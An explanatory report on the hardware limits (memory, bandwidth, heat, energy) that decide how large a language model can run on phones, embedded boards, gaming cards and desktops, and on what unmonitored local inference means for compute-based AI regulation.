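# How large an AI model can run on personal and embedded hardware, and what that means for compute thresholds

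## What limits the size of a model on a device

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. A developer trains a model once, on many chips over weeks or months. Running the trained model is called inference, and most inference happens in data centres owned by the developer or a cloud company. But some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On-device inference means running a model on the user's own hardware, such as a phone, a circuit board in a robot, a gaming PC or a desktop workstation, without sending requests to a provider. Computers that are outside data centres and controlled by their owners are usually called edge devices.

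The size and capability of the models people can run on their own devices matter for rules, some in force and some only proposed, that govern AI by amount of computation. Some of these rules are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and others on the number of chips in one place. Both kinds rest on the observation that the strongest models have needed large installations, which are hard to hide. A provider can log every request to its servers, but nobody logs requests to a model running on a personal device.

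### What a provider can observe

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 to find records that a regulator could use. All four companies meter each request in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and tie it to an authenticated account. They count reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens. Most can also tell which region handled a request. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though under some customers' terms it keeps none, and Google's standard period is 90 days.

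The records are incomplete. None of the four companies reports the energy used by a single request. A log gives the region that admitted and routed the request, but that region does not identify the chip that processed it.

A cloud company that rents out whole machines sees less of the conversation but more about the hardware: who pays, which chips they rent, how many and for how long. Here, "monitored compute" means all hardware whose use a cloud company, model provider or government can observe or has a right to be told about.

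Running a model at home creates none of these records. Ansari rates twenty methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement using evidence of what commercial providers do, and treats local use as a gap in the methods' coverage. A shop may know who bought the computer and a website may know who downloaded the model, but neither learns what the owner asked it. People can also share copies on a portable drive. The remaining constraints are physical, and the first is memory.

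### Fitting a model into memory

Everything a model has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. To process text, the computer converts it into numbers and multiplies them by the weights. The memory the weights take up is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each one.

*bytes of weights = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

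A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for published models. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that memory is a constraint on large hardware as well as small devices, since NVIDIA's H100, a standard data-centre chip, has 80 GB.

Quantization shrinks the model file by storing each parameter with fewer bits. The software divides the parameters into small blocks, keeps one scale factor per block, and rounds every number in the block to one of a few levels, such as 16 levels for four bits. Most methods do this after training (Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025, *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising*), which lets hobbyists compress a model that somebody else released. A developer can also train a model with the rounding in place, which loses less quality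 but requires its own training run. Home users commonly choose four bits because the loss of accuracy tends to be small at that level and to grow quickly below it.

At 4 bits, the formula gives 35 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. The real figure is nearer 40 GB, because the scale factors also take up memory and the software usually keeps a few sensitive layers at higher precision.

All this assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to produce every token. Many large open-weight models now use a mixture of experts instead. This design divides much of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those in its file, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion total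 parameters and 13 billion active ones.

The design saves no memory because the router may choose any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. The formula gives 142 GB for V4 Flash at 4 bits. Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026), a guide by a company that sells remote-access software for home servers, puts the actual requirement at 151 GB.

Text takes memory as well. For each token that it reads or writes, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens consult. The computer stores them in the KV cache so that it need not work them out again at every step. With the cache, Abstreiter and colleagues note, the work in the attention layers, where tokens consult one another, grows in proportion to the length of the text; without it, the work grows with the square of the length. The price is a store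 that swells as the conversation goes on:

*bytes of KV cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number*

Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, its key-value cache takes about 0.33 MB of memory per token. The cache for a text of 32,000 tokens takes about 10 GB, and for 131,000 tokens about 43 GB, which is more than the quantized weights take. Users can also quantize the cache, and some newer designs keep a much smaller one. Even so, a device that can only just hold a model's weights has no memory left for a long document.

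### How fast it runs

Inference has two stages, each limited by a different part of the hardware. In prefill, the computer reads the prompt. It has all of the prompt's tokens at once, so it can use each parameter it fetches from memory for hundreds or thousands of them, and the limit is how fast the chip can multiply. In decode, the computer writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. It has to fetch all the active parameters again for every token, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory.

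*arithmetic per token ≈ 2 × active parameters*

*tokens per second, at most = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

The factor of 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Engineers count both in FLOP, or floating-point operations.

The dense model of 70 billion parameters takes up about 40 GB at 4 bits. Apple's best laptop chip, the M5 Max, reads memory at up to 614 GB per second, which limits the model to about 15 tokens per second. The M5 Ultra in the Mac Studio, a desktop that Apple (2026) announced in August, reads at 1.2 TB per second, which doubles the ceiling to 30. Both ceilings are above ten tokens per second, which is already somewhat faster than most people read.

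For a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters, such as V4 Flash, the chip reads about 7 GB per token, including overhead. The maximum speed would be nearly 90 tokens per second with a memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second, and about 170 with 1.2 TB per second. On the desktop, the mixture therefore runs more than five times as fast as the dense model, although its file is almost four times as large. The 151 GB file does not fit in the laptop's 128 GB of memory, so the laptop estimate applies only if the owner finds a smaller version.

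Real machines fall short of these ceilings. Pinggy puts the usual efficiency at 60 to 80 per cent, which would mean 18 to 24 tokens per second for the dense model on the desktop. Measurements on the older M3 Ultra, which has 819 GB per second of memory bandwidth, show a wider gap. Its ceiling for a 70-billion-parameter model is about 20 tokens per second, but the guide lists results between 6.5 and 15.5. Some of that spread is to be expected, because the chip has to read the KV cache as well as the weights, and the cache grows with the text.

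Most of a chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused during decode. Generating thirty tokens per second with the dense model takes about 4 trillion operations per second, and even a gaming card can do hundreds of times that. Arithmetic capacity matters more during prefill, when a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes the same model 1.4 quadrillion operations. By Pinggy's figures, the M3 Ultra processed prompts at 103 to 150 tokens per second, so its owner would wait more than a minute for the first word of the answer. Apple advertises prompt processing up to 4 times as fast on the M5 Ultra, while memory bandwidth rose by only half. The bandwidth increase matters more to someone chatting in short messages, but a coding agent may read tens of thousands of tokens of files before it writes a few lines, so the wait before the first token can account for most of the response time.

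### The hardware, from a phone to a rack

The table sets seven machines side by side.

The phone row follows Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief*, which gives a memory clock of 5,300 MHz but no bandwidth. With the 64-bit connection usual in phones, that clock gives a bandwidth of about 85 GB per second. Qualcomm released a successor in September 2026, and Business Today's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 series is here* lists the same 24 GB memory limit. The arithmetic speed in the row comes from older phones. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2 to 6.5 trillion operations per second for mobile graphics processors.

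The robot computer is NVIDIA's Jetson T5000. Its memory and speed are the figures NVIDIA publishes for the T5000, but the power and price are for the *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*, the version sold to engineers. The gaming card is NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, and the server is a DGX H100 with eight H100 chips. The rack is a GB300 NVL72 with 72 chips from a generation that NVIDIA began shipping in 2025.

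| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Arithmetic speed, trillion operations per second | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5) | up to 24 GB | about 85 GB/s | 2–6.5 at 16 bits (older phones) | – | varies by phone |
| Robot computer (Jetson T5000) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 1,035 at 4 bits | 40–130 W | $5,499 |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | about 1,680 at 4 bits | 575 W | $1,999 at launch |
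| Laptop (MacBook Pro, M5 Max) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | – | – | above $3,899 |
| Desktop (Mac Studio, M5 Ultra) | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | – | about 200 W | above $9,499 |
| Eight-chip server (DGX H100) | 640 GB | 27 TB/s | 7,900 at 16 bits | up to 10.2 kW | no list price |
| Data-centre rack (GB300 NVL72) | about 20 TB | 576 TB/s | about 1,100,000 at 4 bits | about 140 kW | no list price |

Chips work faster at lower precision, so speeds at 4 bits and 16 bits are not directly comparable. Apple describes its chips' AI speed as a multiple of earlier models' speed, so dashes in the table mark where there is no absolute figure. The laptop reaches 614 GB per second only with the larger of two graphics processors, according to Apple's *MacBook Pro (16-inch, M5 Pro or M5 Max)*. Its starting price was $3,899 before any added memory, according to Tom's Guide's *New MacBook Pro M5 Pro and M5 Max announced*.

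The desktop's price is also a lower bound. Tom's Guide's *Apple just announced the new Mac Studio with M5 Ultra* gives a starting price of $5,499, and Pinggy reports that upgrading from the basic 96 GB of memory to 256 GB adds $4,000. The 512 GB version costs even more and, according to Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications, is available only with the most expensive processor. Memory has become more expensive in general. Apple raised the price of one MacBook Pro by $300 in June and blamed a shortage of memory chips, according to Popular Science's *Apple just dropped the AI-oriented M6 chip into the iMac*.

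Dividing bandwidth by memory gives the number of times per second a machine can read its entire memory, which is also its top speed, in tokens per second, with a dense model that fills that memory. The result is 56 for the gaming card, 42 for the server, about 29 for the rack, 4.8 for the laptop, 2.3 for the desktop and 2.1 for the robot computer. Data-centre chips and gaming cards use fast, expensive memory, while the larger edge devices use a lot of slower memory. A dense model that fills the desktop's memory would therefore run slowly. Pinggy reports that a dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters ran at 2.9 tokens per second on the older M3 Ultra. Mixture-of-experts models suit these machines because they need a lot of memory but read little of it at a time. Without them, a 512 GB desktop would be much less useful for AI than its memory suggests.

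The gaming card, by contrast, is fast enough to produce 45 tokens per second from the 40 GB model but doesn't have enough memory to hold it.

Rules on hardware often use H100-equivalents as a unit. One equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, the chip in the server row, which can perform about 990 trillion operations per second and has 80 GB of memory.

### Energy, and why servers need less of it

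*joules per token = watts ÷ tokens per second*

A desktop that draws 200 watts and writes 20 to 25 tokens per second uses 8 to 10 joules per token. At that rate, a million tokens, enough text for several long novels, would take 2 to 3 kilowatt-hours and cost about 50 cents at household electricity prices. The robot computer at its full 130 watts would use about 19 joules per token on the same dense model, because its slower memory limits it to 7 tokens per second.

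With a single user, the eight-chip server is no more energy-efficient than the desktop. It could read the 40 GB of weights 670 times a second, producing one token each time, so at 10,200 watts it would use 15 joules per token. But a server usually batches requests from many users. It fetches each block of weights once and applies it to every user's next token before fetching the next block. With 64 users in the batch, one pass over the weights yields 64 tokens, and the energy per token falls to about a quarter of a joule, roughly thirty to forty times less than on the desktop.

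The gain from batching stops growing at about 84 users in this example, where the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Beyond that, more users slow everyone down. Each user also has a separate KV cache, which the chips must store and read on top of the weights. Mixture-of-experts models need large batches to benefit, because different users' tokens go to different experts. All of these numbers are upper limits that real servers only partly reach, but batching clearly increases the number of users a server can handle.

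Cost therefore draws ordinary users towards monitored compute, but 50 cents per million tokens does little to deter someone who has a reason to stay out of the logs. Desktop owners can also process requests in batches. This doesn't help with a single conversation, but running ten or twenty agents in parallel produces several tokens per pass over the weights, as long as all their caches fit in memory.

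### Running a model that does not fit

A model larger than a device's memory can still run through storage streaming. The model file stays in flash storage, the program treats it as though it were memory, and the operating system loads pieces as needed and drops others to make room. The amount of memory then limits how fast the model runs rather than whether it can run, because flash is much slower than memory. Tom's Guide reports a speed of up to 14.5 GB per second for the M5 Max laptop's drive, about a fortieth of the laptop's memory bandwidth.

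*seconds per token ≈ bytes read from memory ÷ memory bandwidth + bytes read from storage ÷ storage bandwidth*

If the whole dense model had to come from that drive, each token would take almost 3 seconds. A mixture of experts is faster because the device fetches only the experts that the router selects, and some of those are already in memory. Pinggy cites a test on a PC with a total of 120 GB of memory, running a 212 GB version of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. Each token needs about 12 GB of weights, and about 5 GB of that would have to come from the drive. The drive delivered 2 to 5 GB per second, so the formula gives 0.4 to 1 token per second. The PC generated slightly more, 1.0 to 1.3 tokens per second, probably because the parts of the model used for every token stayed in memory.

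That speed is too slow for chat, but if left running for eight hours, the PC would generate around 30,000 tokens, enough for a long report or a fair amount of code. So the largest model a device can run depends partly on how long its owner will wait.

### Training compute, and what it leaves out

Rules on training count operations too, but they count a different set of them.

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

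Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, 2 in the forward pass and about 4 in the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, somewhat below the 10²⁵ at which European law presumes a systemic risk. Training a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters on the same text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

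This formula does not include the total number of parameters. The mixture-of-experts model needs almost four times the memory of the dense model but less than a fifth of the training compute. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to the hardware a model will run on. A developer can also keep a model small enough for a phone and improve it by training it on more text. The developer does this extra computation only once, during training.

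Distillation weakens the connection further. The developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student learns from worked answers, and often from the reasoning that led to them, rather than from raw text alone, and can end up better than ordinary training would make a model of its size. Abstreiter and colleagues credit distillation and quantization as the advances that made language models practical on small devices. The formula gives a modest figure for the student because it leaves out the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

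### Two meanings of "capable"

What a model of a given size can do matters as much as its size and speed. One of two ways to measure this is a score on a broad index, which combines the results of many tests in mathematics, coding, knowledge and reasoning into a single number. Researchers can use such scores to compare a model running on a gaming graphics card with the best model in any data centre, and measure how many months behind it is.

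The other is the ability to do a particular dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding an untrained person through the production of a pathogen. This ability can change separately from the index score. A developer can raise a student model's score by distilling it on school-style problems without making it any better at dangerous tasks. Someone else can train a middling open-weight model on examples of working attacks and get a specialist whose score hardly changes. Unlike the index, a dangerous task also has a threshold at which a model is good enough. A local model may reach that threshold while trailing the best models by a year, and it remains capable of the task however much the best models improve.

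## Phones and embedded boards

Engineers who want to run a language model in a drone, a factory controller or a satellite ground station often start with a single-board computer, which has its processor, memory and connectors on one circuit board. These boards cost a few hundred dollars and typically have 8 GB of memory or less, enough for a model with a few billion parameters. High-end phones have more memory, and in 2026 developers found ways to run models on them several times larger than would normally fit.

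### Single-board computers

In March 2025, Abstreiter and colleagues tested how large a model an 8 GB board can run. They ran eleven models, with 0.5 to 9.2 billion parameters, at 4 bits on a Raspberry Pi 5 and on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, which has a small graphics processor. Each model had to summarize a short story in 100 tokens.

The Jetson's operating system and background programs left less than 7 GB for the model. From about 6 billion parameters upwards, some configurations ran out of memory, and the boards had to reload parts of the model from a memory card for every answer. With a context of about 1,000 tokens, the largest model slowed down sharply on the CPUs and made the Jetson crash and restart when it ran on the GPU. An 8 GB board can therefore run a model of about 4 billion parameters comfortably, or up to 8 billion if the text is short.

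*Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026), first released in April, is the newer benchmark. The team compared four boards and ran one of them, the Jetson, both with and without its graphics processor. The models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, again at 4 bits. Every model got the same prompt, to explain why the sky is blue, and stopped after 100 tokens. The team averaged five runs and measured the whole board's power draw, including when idle.

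All results in the table are for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The power column is speed multiplied by energy per token.

| Board | Price | Tokens per second | Power | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5Stack LLM module | $100 | 2.6 | 1.5 W | 0.6 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | $223 | 0.3 | 10.6 W | 35 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with AI accelerator | $452 | 6.3 | 5.6 W | 0.9 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super, ordinary processor | $305 | 6.9 | 12.6 W | 1.8 |
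| Jetson Orin Nano Super, graphics processor | $305 | 9.1 | 10.6 W | 1.2 |

A model with 3 billion parameters was slower on every setup. It generated 6.3 tokens per second on the Jetson's graphics processor, 1 on the Pi with its accelerator, and 0.14 on the Pi alone, where each token took 77 joules.

Renney and colleagues conclude that accelerators can make a board up to 40 times more energy-efficient, but that number depends on a result for the bare Pi that is hard to believe. The Pi's memory can deliver about 17 GB per second and the model takes up about 1 GB, so the Pi could generate at most about 17 tokens per second, more than fifty times what the team measured. In the team's table, the Jetson's ordinary processor is 23 times as fast as the Pi's, whereas Abstreiter and colleagues compared the same two kinds of processor, with the same 4-bit format, and found the Jetson only 32 to 67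 per cent faster. Miranda and colleagues also cite measurements of several joules per token on a Raspberry Pi, well below the figure of 35 for Renney and colleagues' Pi. The Pi may have been slowed by overheating, which Abstreiter and colleagues saw in their first runs before they fitted a heatsink.

The other boards also fell well short of their ceilings. The Jetson's memory bandwidth of 102 GB per second would allow about 100 tokens per second with this model, but it produced 9. Part of the gap arises because the measurement counts the wait for the first token as generation time. Much of the rest is probably due to software, since the team mostly used a popular program with its default settings. The figures are therefore a fair guide to the speed an engineer would get without tuning, but not to what the hardware can do.

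### Robots and vehicles

NVIDIA's Jetson T5000, a robot computer from the Thor generation, has 128 GB of memory, sixteen times as much as these boards. It could hold a mixture-of-experts model with about 200 billion total parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 113 GB with overhead, leaving about 15 GB for everything else, including the software that handles the robot's cameras and movements.

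Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller mixture of experts from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token, so the chip would read only about 1.7 GB per token. At 273 GB per second, it could generate at most 160 tokens per second. A more realistic 100 tokens per second at the full 130 watts would use 1.3 joules per token, about as much as the Jetson Orin Nano used on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The dense 70-billion-parameter model suits this machine much less well, at 7 tokens per second and 19 joules per token.

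A vehicle can carry a far more capable model than a small drone can. Renney and colleagues cite 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram for drone batteries, so running the larger computer for an hour at 130 watts would take 0.5 to 1.4 kg of battery. That is a serious load for a small drone, whereas an hour on the Jetson Orin Nano would take only 40 to 120 grams. An electric car with a 60 kWh battery could run the larger computer for more than 400 hours.

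### How much of a phone's memory a model can use

Published figures for phone memory differ widely. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 to 4 GB for most smartphones, while Miranda and colleagues give 6 to 12 GB as typical. The lower range may describe old and cheap phones still in use, but it does not match the phones on sale. Samsung's mid-range Galaxy A35 comes with up to 8 GB, the iPhone 17 Pro Max has 12 GB, and Qualcomm's best phone chips support up to 24 GB.

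An app can use only part of a device's memory, because the operating system and other apps share it. An iPhone with 12 GB makes about 6 GB available to a single app, according to figures from the compression company PrismML in The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*. The limit may be a little higher, since testers have run models that peaked at 6.9 GB of memory on an iPhone 17 Pro. AtomGradient's *Layer-Streaming Offloading* describes a model with 6.9 GB of weights that crashed an 8 GB iPad when loaded in the usual way.

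With ordinary 4-bit quantization, a 12 GB iPhone can run a model with up to about 9 billion parameters. Android phones with more memory can run larger models. *Video of GPT-OSS 20B running on a phone* (Willison, 2025) points to a demonstration of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model on a Snapdragon phone, which needed at least 16 GB of memory.

Stronger compression raises the limit without new hardware. PrismML took a dense Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which needs about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and reduced it to little more than one bit per parameter. The resulting 3.9 GB file fits on an iPhone with room for a KV cache. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* reports that in PrismML's own tests the compressed model averaged 76.1 on 15 benchmarks, against 85.0 for the original. Its mathematics and coding scores hardly fell, but its score for understanding images fell from 72.6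 to 59.6. A conventionally compressed version averaged 72.7 and took up 9.4 GB.

Rising memory prices make such methods more important. NVIDIA launched its Jetson Thor developer kit at $3,499 in August 2025 and now charges $5,499. The 8 GB Raspberry Pi 5 cost $80 when it came out in 2023, and Renney and colleagues list it at $223, though their price may include accessories. Raspberry Pi has blamed memory costs for its price increases.

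The evidence for phones is less direct. Qualcomm's best chips support up to 24 GB of memory, but phone makers decide how much to install. Higher memory prices give them a reason not to add more, or to install less in cheaper phones. If they do this, memory in the average new phone will grow slowly for some time, and any growth in the size of the AI models that phones run would have to come mainly from better software.

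### Heat and battery

A phone that can hold a model may still be unable to run it for long. The model's initial speed depends on memory bandwidth, as it does on larger machines. AtomGradient tested a 4-billion-parameter model (a 2.34 GB file) on an iPhone with 50 GB per second of bandwidth and an iPad with 100 GB per second. The iPhone generated 18.4 tokens per second and the iPad 35.5, both more than 80 per cent of the theoretical maximum for their bandwidth. The iPad was about 1.9 times as fast with every model that ran on both.

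According to Notebookcheck, PrismML's white paper lists Bonsai 27B at 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and about 67,000 tokens per battery charge. A 5,000 milliamp-hour battery, roughly the capacity of that phone's, holds about 19 watt-hours at its nominal 3.85 volts, or 69,000 joules. Generation would therefore use about 1 joule per token, or about 11 watts at that speed.

*energy per token = 69,000 joules ÷ 67,000 tokens ≈ 1 joule*

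*power = 1 joule × 11 tokens per second ≈ 11 watts*

*time to empty the battery = 67,000 tokens ÷ 11 tokens per second ≈ 1 hour 40 minutes*

At eleven watts, the phone draws about as much power as the Jetson Orin Nano, and it has no fan, so it has to lose heat through its case. PrismML found that the chip began to throttle, or slow down to stay cool, after a little over five minutes. If the case could shed 5 watts continuously, the model would settle at about 5 tokens per second.

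Heat limits the size of the model a phone can run, because the energy per token rises with the number of bytes the chip has to read. At fixed power, doubling the active parameters roughly halves the speed the phone can sustain. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore run faster than a dense model of the same total size, if the phone can store it.

By this calculation, continuous use drains the battery by about 1 per cent per minute. Maliakkal and colleagues cite 2 to 5 per cent, which would mean drawing 23 to 58 watts from the same battery. No phone could sustain that, so their range probably comes from smaller batteries or short bursts.

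An owner can ease both limits by plugging the phone in and pointing a fan at it. At 5 tokens per second, a phone left running for eight hours would generate 144,000 tokens. That is several times as many as the streaming PC described earlier could produce in a night, though the phone would be running a much smaller model.

### What phone-sized models can do

Phone makers have mostly chosen models well below the limit, since their customers also want to use other apps. Apple builds a dense model with 3 billion parameters into its devices. Google's first Gemini Nano models had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion. In 2026, Apple added a model with 20 billion parameters for its most powerful devices. This model keeps most of its weights in flash storage and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. It mainly provides more expressive voices and better dictation, according to MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run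 Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026). Apple sends complex reasoning and agentic work to a model on its servers.

Owners can install stronger models themselves. The best outside evidence on these is Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (August 2026). The firm scored 41 compressed models on five tests of software tool use, instruction following, factual recall, scientific reasoning and mathematics. Liquid AI timed the models on an iPhone 17 Pro, where 33 ran. Liquid AI makes some of the leading models in the ranking, but Artificial Analysis did the scoring and checked the timing method.

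Two models with about 3 billion parameters shared first place with an average of 63 out of 100. One of them, Nanbeige4.2-3B, scored 96 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and 67 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. Two models with 9 billion parameters averaged 61 and 62. Their extra size helped less than expected because the test limited each answer to 16,000 tokens, and one of the two often needed more.

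A time limit greatly changes the ranking, because phones generate text slowly and models that reason at length may not finish. When Artificial Analysis counted only what a model could write in one minute on the phone, Nanbeige4.2-3B's score fell from 63 to 18. At 14 tokens per second, it could write only about 850 tokens per answer and rarely finished its reasoning. A mixture-of-experts model with about 8 billion total and 1 billion active parameters ranked first, with a score of 47.

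Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models come in two sizes for phones, E2B and E4B. The number in each name is the count of "effective" parameters in billions, which excludes large look-up tables. The E4B file is 4.8 GB at 4 bits. In reasoning mode, E4B scored within two points of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and generated 5.2 million tokens across all the tests, compared with Qwen's 74.5 million. Without reasoning and with the one-minute limit, E4B scored 44.

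The best of these models answered only 15 per cent of the factual questions correctly, which is unsurprising because a few billion parameters can store only a limited number of facts. The models also rarely finish the long agentic tasks that developers use to compare frontier models. Artificial Analysis left those tests out because nearly every small model would have scored close to zero. Breaking into a company's network is a similarly long task with many steps.

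### Thirty-five billion parameters in 2.5 GB

In the autumn of 2026, a company called Edge0 reported running Edge0-35B, a modified version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on an iPhone 18 Pro Max. According to Edge0 (2026), the model generates more than 37 tokens per second in about 2.5 GB of memory. It has more than ten times as many parameters as Apple's built-in 3-billion-parameter model.

The weights cannot all be in that memory. At 4 bits each, 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 GB, and *edge0* (Park, 2026), a summary of the company's code for Korean developers, puts the actual files at about 23 GB. Fitting the weights into 2.5 GB would require 0.57 bits per parameter, about half of what Bonsai uses.

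*share of the weights in memory, at most = 2.5 GB ÷ 17.5 GB ≈ 14 per cent*

At least 86 per cent of the model therefore has to stay in flash storage at any moment. The program fetches experts from there as needed and tries to predict which ones it will use next.

Apple's engineers rejected this approach because, they write, flash is too slow to exchange experts for every token. Their own 20-billion-parameter model instead selects a set of experts for each prompt and changes it only occasionally. A rough calculation shows how tightly flash speed limits Edge0-35B. The model has 40 layers with 256 experts each, so each expert is at most about 1.7 MB. If a token uses four experts per layer, as Park's summary indicates, it needs 160 experts, or about 0.27 GB. Reading all of them from flash at 37 tokens per second would require about 10 GB per second. Fast flash in recent Android phones reads at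 about 4 GB per second. If the iPhone's is similar, more than half of the experts needed for each token must already be in memory.

That is possible, because successive tokens often use the same experts. The 2.5 GB also probably leaves out some of the memory that the model uses. The program reads the experts from a file, and an operating system normally keeps recently read parts of a file in free memory without counting them as the app's own. The model may therefore benefit from several more gigabytes than the figure suggests, and slow down when other apps need the space.

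The claim is also consistent with phone memory bandwidth. Generating each token requires reading three billion active parameters, which take up 1.5 GB at 4 bits each. At the reported speed, that requires about 56 GB per second, and a current high-end phone provides about 85 GB per second.

The figure of 37 tokens per second is Edge0's own measurement. The closest outside comparison is *BigMoeOnEdge*, a free program by the developer Helldez that also streams experts from flash. It ran the original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 5 to 6 tokens per second on an Android phone with 12 GB of memory. Edge0's result is six or seven times faster, which could be because it used a newer phone and its version of the model uses fewer experts per token. Edge0's prediction of experts is a smaller factor, since by the company's own account it adds at most 59 per cent to the speed. Until someone else times Edge0-35B on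 a phone, 5 to 6 tokens per second is the safer figure for a model of this size, and 37 is a plausible upper end.

| Model | Total parameters | Speed, tokens per second | Phone | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | about 3 billion | 14 | iPhone 17 Pro | Artificial Analysis |
| Bonsai 27B | 27 billion | 11 | iPhone 17 Pro Max | PrismML |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 5–6 | Android, 12 GB | Helldez |
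| Edge0-35B | 35 billion | above 37 | iPhone 18 Pro Max | Edge0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 0.6 | iPhone 17 Pro | TweakTown |

The last row describes an experiment. TweakTown reports that a developer adapted a laptop streaming program for the iPhone and ran a model with 397 billion parameters. A 100-token reply would take almost three minutes. Helldez describes running a model with 284 billion parameters on a phone with 12 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, that model needs about 150 GB of storage, which many expensive phones have.

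The quality of Edge0-35B's answers is harder to establish than their speed. The company's results for a smaller model, Edge0-8B, give some idea of how much quality is lost to compression. On five benchmarks, Edge0 measured an average score of 69.9 for the compressed model and 72.7 for the 16-bit original. The losses were larger on some of the benchmarks, with the score on a mathematics competition falling from 73.3 to 63.3 and the score for following instructions from 60.6 to 53.9.

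Edge0 also gives a peak of 1 GiB of memory for the smaller model, but only for short texts. At about 3,300 tokens, the KV cache alone raises the requirement to around 3.3 GiB. If the larger model behaves similarly, 2.5 GB would be enough for a brief exchange but not for an agent that reads long files. The company considers the smaller model weakest at agentic work. In the model card, it rates the preview version as poor at tool use, multi-step planning and long autonomous tasks, and promises improvement in the full release.

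## One gaming graphics card: how far it trails the best models

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory, enough to hold a model of 30 to 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. One measure of how far such a model trails the best ones is the frontier lag, which is the time between the first model of any kind reaching a given score and the first model that fits on the card reaching it.

### Epoch AI's measurement in 2025

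The research group Epoch AI measured the lag in August 2025. It first worked out which models would fit on the best gaming card of each period, assuming 4-bit weights (0.54 bytes per parameter with overhead), a KV cache for 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GiB for other software.

*memory needed = weights + KV cache + other software*

*27 billion parameters: 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB*

The RTX 4090 has 24 GB (22.4 GiB) of memory, so the group counted models with up to 28 billion parameters as fitting on it. For the RTX 5090, which replaced it in early 2025, the limit was 40 billion.

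The allowance for the cache is generous, since Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters would need only about a fifth as much memory for the same text at the same precision. But 8,000 tokens is short for a reasoning model. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. By its formula, the cache for that many tokens would take 15 GiB and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090. The two errors roughly cancel, so 40 billion is still a fair limit.

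The group then compared the best models under the limit with the best models of any size, on four measures.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several tests combined, including the two above | 6.3 months |
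| LM Arena | Users' preferences between models' answers | 12.4 months |

For each measure, the group plotted scores against release dates and fitted one straight line to the top small models and another to the frontier. The lag is the average horizontal distance between the lines. These lags gave the headline range of 6 to 12 months.

Two pairs of models from the group's data illustrate the lag. Google's Gemma 2 27B came out in June 2024 and scored 1,286 on LM Arena, just above the 1,275 of OpenAI's GPT-4 from a year earlier. Gemma has 27 billion parameters, while Epoch AI lists 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B came out in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1, and scored within two points of it on each of the other three measures. On GPQA Diamond, for example, EXAONE scored 74 and o1 scored 75.

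The average lag on LM Arena over the whole period overstates the lag at the end of it, because small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models only 80. The best small model in July 2025 scored 1,382, a level that frontier models had passed about eight months earlier.

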